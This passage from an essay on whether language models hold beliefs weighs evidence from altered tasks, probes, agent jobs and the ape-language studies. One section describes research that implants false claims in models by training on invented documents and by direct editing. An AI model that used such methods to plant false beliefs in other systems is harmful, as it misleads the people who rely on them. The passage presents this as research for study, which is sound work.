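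Rushing thinks few critics would defend the lopsided rule once it was spelled out, and offers them a subtler one. It says that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless we know something else about the system, such as that its words are connected with things in the world. Rushing proves that this rule also fails, given some assumptions its defenders accept. Success is supposed to support the ability among connected systems, and failure is supposed to count against it among unconnected ones. Success can then be neutral overall only if it is also evidence that the system is unconnected. Anyone who followed the rule would therefore have to treat failure, even a dustbin's failure to answer questions, as evidence that the system's words are connected with the world.

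A critic can avoid this result by being certain from the start that models lack the connection and that belief requires it. No behaviour will then change her mind, but she has to defend her certainty on grounds other than behaviour, such as a causal-history condition.

The interpreter might also say that success is only weak evidence of belief. Rushing objects that this can be right only if the behaviour was very likely anyway, and that we would then be treating sophisticated behaviour as commonplace. This objection is weaker for language models, because sensible answers to familiar questions are commonplace from them. That is a good reason to give such answers a likelihood ratio near 1, but not to do the same for answers to altered questions.

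### The robustness argument

Critics who use altered tasks usually reason as a tutor might. Her student does well on her arithmetic tests, but when other teachers set the questions, he does no better than chance. She begins to suspect that he has cheated, or that she has been reusing old questions. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the same reasoning for models in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
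2. The model fails on a task of that type.
3. So we should lower our credence that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They accept that this can be good reasoning, but raise four difficulties for anyone who applies it.

A model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the belief. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do on a given occasion. Language models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a fault of perception. An awkward task lowers a believer's chance of passing too, so failure is weaker evidence against belief. If the glass-box question also required a count of letters, and a believer passed it only 40 per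 cent of the time, a failure would divide the odds of belief by about 1.2 instead of 7.

People also fail in systematic ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may go wrong on the altered surgeon riddle for a similar reason, by jumping too quickly from a familiar question to a learned answer. An interpreter can investigate this with a second question. Someone who answered "two" will usually correct herself if asked who built the Ark, and if a model does the same, that is some evidence that it had the belief all along.

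Contamination is also a problem, because it raises the imitator's chance of passing. Developers seldom publish their training text, so outsiders often can't check whether a question was in it. New questions help, but it isn't clear how new they have to be. Changing Sally's name to Priya probably leaves an imitator's chance at 0.95, but a wholly different plot may lower it. Gilestro lists ordinary precautions, including problems written after the model's training ended, audits of the training data, and "canary strings", unique character sequences that test-setters put in their files to make copies easy to find.

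The last difficulty is how finely to define the capability. On one theory, believers feel discomfort when they meet evidence against their beliefs, so a model that feels none has no beliefs, however well it performs. On Dennett's view, a chess computer has beliefs. For an interpretationist, the relevant tasks are those on which attributing the belief yields a definite prediction, which partly resolves the difficulty. She should write these tasks down before running the test, or she will be tempted to decide that any task the model fails was never relevant.

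None of these difficulties defeats the argument, because its conclusion is only that we should lower our credence. They do show that how much we should lower it depends on the task, and that a single failure is seldom decisive.

### Other words, other conclusions, other deeds

An interpreter can alter a task so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. She can also keep the facts fixed and check whether the model remains consistent with them when she rewords a question, asks about something that follows from the answer, or sets a task that depends on it.

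Rewording a question is the weakest of these checks, because where writers agree, an imitator will give the same answer to every wording. The interpreter learns more where writers disagree and their wording shows which side they are on. For example, people who think the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays call Shakespeare "the man from Stratford", so an imitator should lean towards Oxford when a question uses that phrase. If a model still credits Shakespeare, and isn't playing a part, that is evidence against imitation.

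A model's inferences are a better test of whether it believes something than its statements alone, provided that people haven't already written those inferences down for it to imitate. Its actions are also a better test, because a false belief that does no harm in conversation can make a task fail.

Someone can behave inconsistently and still hold a belief. Friedman and Duede mention the view that beliefs come in fragments, with different situations bringing out different ones. A woman may know that her office moved last month, give the new address to anyone who asks, and still drive to the old building. We can predict that she will make this mistake when she drives by habit. An interpreter who attributes fragmented beliefs to a model should likewise be able to predict when it will go wrong. If the interpreter can always invent another fragment afterwards, the attribution doesn't predict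 anything.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can separate belief from imitation by giving a model a false belief that hardly any human writer has expressed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with 24 false claims, mostly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims concerned events too recent to appear in the model's training text, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent news or were plausible-sounding technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A few were obviously false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

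They compared three methods of implanting a claim:

- **Prompting.** They had another model write twenty persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective.
- **Direct editing.** They used a technique called AlphaEdit to change the parts of the network associated with a particular fact.
- **Training on invented documents.** They generated articles, papers and textbook passages from a world in which the claim was true, and trained the model on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

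One of the claims was that cooks normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far the claim spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. To see how firmly the model held the claim, they told it that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers left out those it found ambiguous.

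Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompted models used the claim in tasks and in indirect reasoning, but tended to drop it when challenged. Models trained on documents used it just as widely and mostly kept it when challenged, except for some of the flagrant claims. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one transcript, a Qwen model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

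Human writing about cakes can't explain these answers. The critic can reasonably say that the model is now imitating the invented documents, which included background and implications as well as the bare claim. But the documents were prose, and the model also used the false temperature when it wrote oven software. Slocum and colleagues also found that a varied set of documents taught the model the claim much better than paraphrases of the same text did. Researchers could test the critic's explanation more strictly by keeping one particular consequence of the claim out of every document and then checking whether the model infers it.

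A prompted model behaves like a barrister who accepts a claim for the purposes of a trial, while a model that has learned the claim from documents behaves more like someone who believes it. Persistence is not a pure sign of belief, though, because people should give up a false belief when they hear good arguments against it. A man who had learned the wrong temperature from a misprinted cookbook, for example, ought to change his mind after four rounds of good argument.

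The claim about gravity produced the oddest behaviour. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Imitation explains this fairly well, since the model could be writing like a textbook from the invented world in the first setting and like a physicist correcting an error in the second. It is hard to find a single belief about gravity that would explain both.

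Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models. Probes for truth usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, after prompting as well as after training. Since the prompted models abandoned the claim so easily, this result can't establish belief without behavioural evidence. The researchers then trained stricter probes to find any internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training text ended. As Slocum and colleagues note, detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probe may have responded to a quirk of the invented documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

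### Taking text away

Developers could instead delete every version of the Sally story, and every discussion of it, from the training text, but leave in ordinary stories about people who look for things where they left them. If the model then solved the problem, it could not be repeating anyone's solution.

The Othello researchers did this on a small scale. They left every game that opened on C5 out of the training data, and the network still made legal moves in such games. They could be sure the filter had missed nothing, because each game was a list of moves and they only had to check the first. Prose is much harder to filter. If a million passages bear on a topic and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand remain, which may be enough to learn from. Developers would also have to train a new model from scratch for each topic they wanted to test.

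A filter can also remove too much. People learn about false beliefs partly by hearing others talk about them, so a child who had never heard such talk might fail the test too. A pass is therefore stronger evidence for belief than a failure is against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that after filtering, a system capable of forming the belief would pass 40 per cent of the time and an imitator 2 per cent. A pass would multiply the odds that the system can form the belief by 20, while a failure would divide them by only about 1.6.

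A model can't have read what people wrote after its training text ended, so testers value new problems as an easy but rough way to filter out imitation. But a new problem may closely resemble an old one, and its date doesn't show whether it does.

### Long tasks with tools

A belief is supposed to guide what someone does over hours or weeks, and people now give language models jobs long enough to test this. For example, an agent repairing a small shop's software might see an error message early on showing that the program stores prices in pence, although most such programs store them in pounds. If the agent believes this, it should divide by 100 when it writes the invoice code forty steps later, and it should be suspicious of a sales report that looks a hundred times too large. An agent that writes whatever programmers usually write will treat the prices as pounds. As a control, the researcher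 can give a second copy of the agent the same job on a program that stores prices in pounds, and compare what the two copies do.

Jobs like running a shop show model behavior that doesn't show up in conversation. For example, the shopkeeper Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but soon offered them again.

Acting on a claim isn't enough to show that a model believes it. When Slocum and colleagues set tasks with tools, the prompted models acted on the implanted claims about as readily as the trained ones did. The agent in the shop has the error message in its record and may just be going along with it. To find out more, the researcher could have a colleague convert the prices to pounds halfway through and leave a note about it in a file that the agent will have to open. An agent that believes the claim should change course when it reads the note.

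Longer tasks also give more chances to make a mistake. Someone who applies a belief correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through twenty relevant steps without an error. A researcher who requires a perfect record over those steps will therefore wrongly conclude that most such people lack the belief.

### What the ape-language studies got wrong

Researchers can spoil even a test that is good in principle by how they run and describe it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They address it to researchers who study whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, but it also applies to work on belief.

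Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than a thousand signs and seemed to invent combinations of her own. Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded and tallied every exchange between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. One sequence of sixteen signs only repeated a demand for an orange. Nim might have learned only that making many signs for food got him food.

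The story of Washoe and the swan shows the problem with anecdotes. The studies credit Washoe with 132 signs, which could form 17,424 ordered pairs (132 × 132). Suppose that ten of those pairs would have seemed apt to her keepers at any given moment, and that she produced 5,000 pairs at random. We should then expect about three apt pairs by chance. Her keepers would have remembered those three and forgotten the rest. An interpreter who posts one astonishing conversation with a chatbot has the same problem, as does a critic who posts one absurd mistake. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances.

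Nim's trainers also lacked controls. They repeated the mistake made with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. A prompt can cue a language model in the same way. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that someone had trained it on a falsehood, they also gave it a strong hint about what to say next. Telling the model the same thing about true claims would provide a control. If it abandoned those just as readily, it would only be following the prompt.

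Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers can't avoid mentalistic language entirely, but they object to descriptions that go beyond the result. A network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, for example, does not thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. Their advice is harder for an interpretationist to follow, because she is trying to find out whether mentalistic language fits. Slocum and colleagues go beyond their result when they suggest, from the distinctive internal states of prompted models, that these models "know" the claims are false, though they later warn that this kind of difference need not mean disbelief. It is safer to report first what the model did, then what an imitator would have done, and only then what the model believes.

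### Standards that no human would meet

Researchers who try not to over-attribute mental features can overlook real ones. Gilestro borrows two terms for this error from the study of animals. Frans de Waal's term, anthropodenial, means ruling out humanlike mental features in animals in advance. Cameron Buckner's term, anthropofabulation, means measuring other creatures against a flattering picture of human performance.

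One of Gilestro's examples is a 2025 study in which Loru and colleagues had six language models and a group of untrained people judge the credibility of various news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless called the models' success an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words, and said the people used different and less consistent indicators. It is fair to ask how the models reached their verdicts, since associations between words might fail on an unfamiliar newspaper. Researchers should test that prediction on both the models and the people.

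An interpreter who overrates people and assumes that a real believer always passes has set the believer's chance of failure at zero, so a single failure rules out belief, however many passes came before it. But people got only about 80 per cent of the altered riddles right. If a believer's chance of passing is 0.8 and an imitator's is still 0.3, a failure divides the odds of belief by 3.5, and two further passes more than make up for it.
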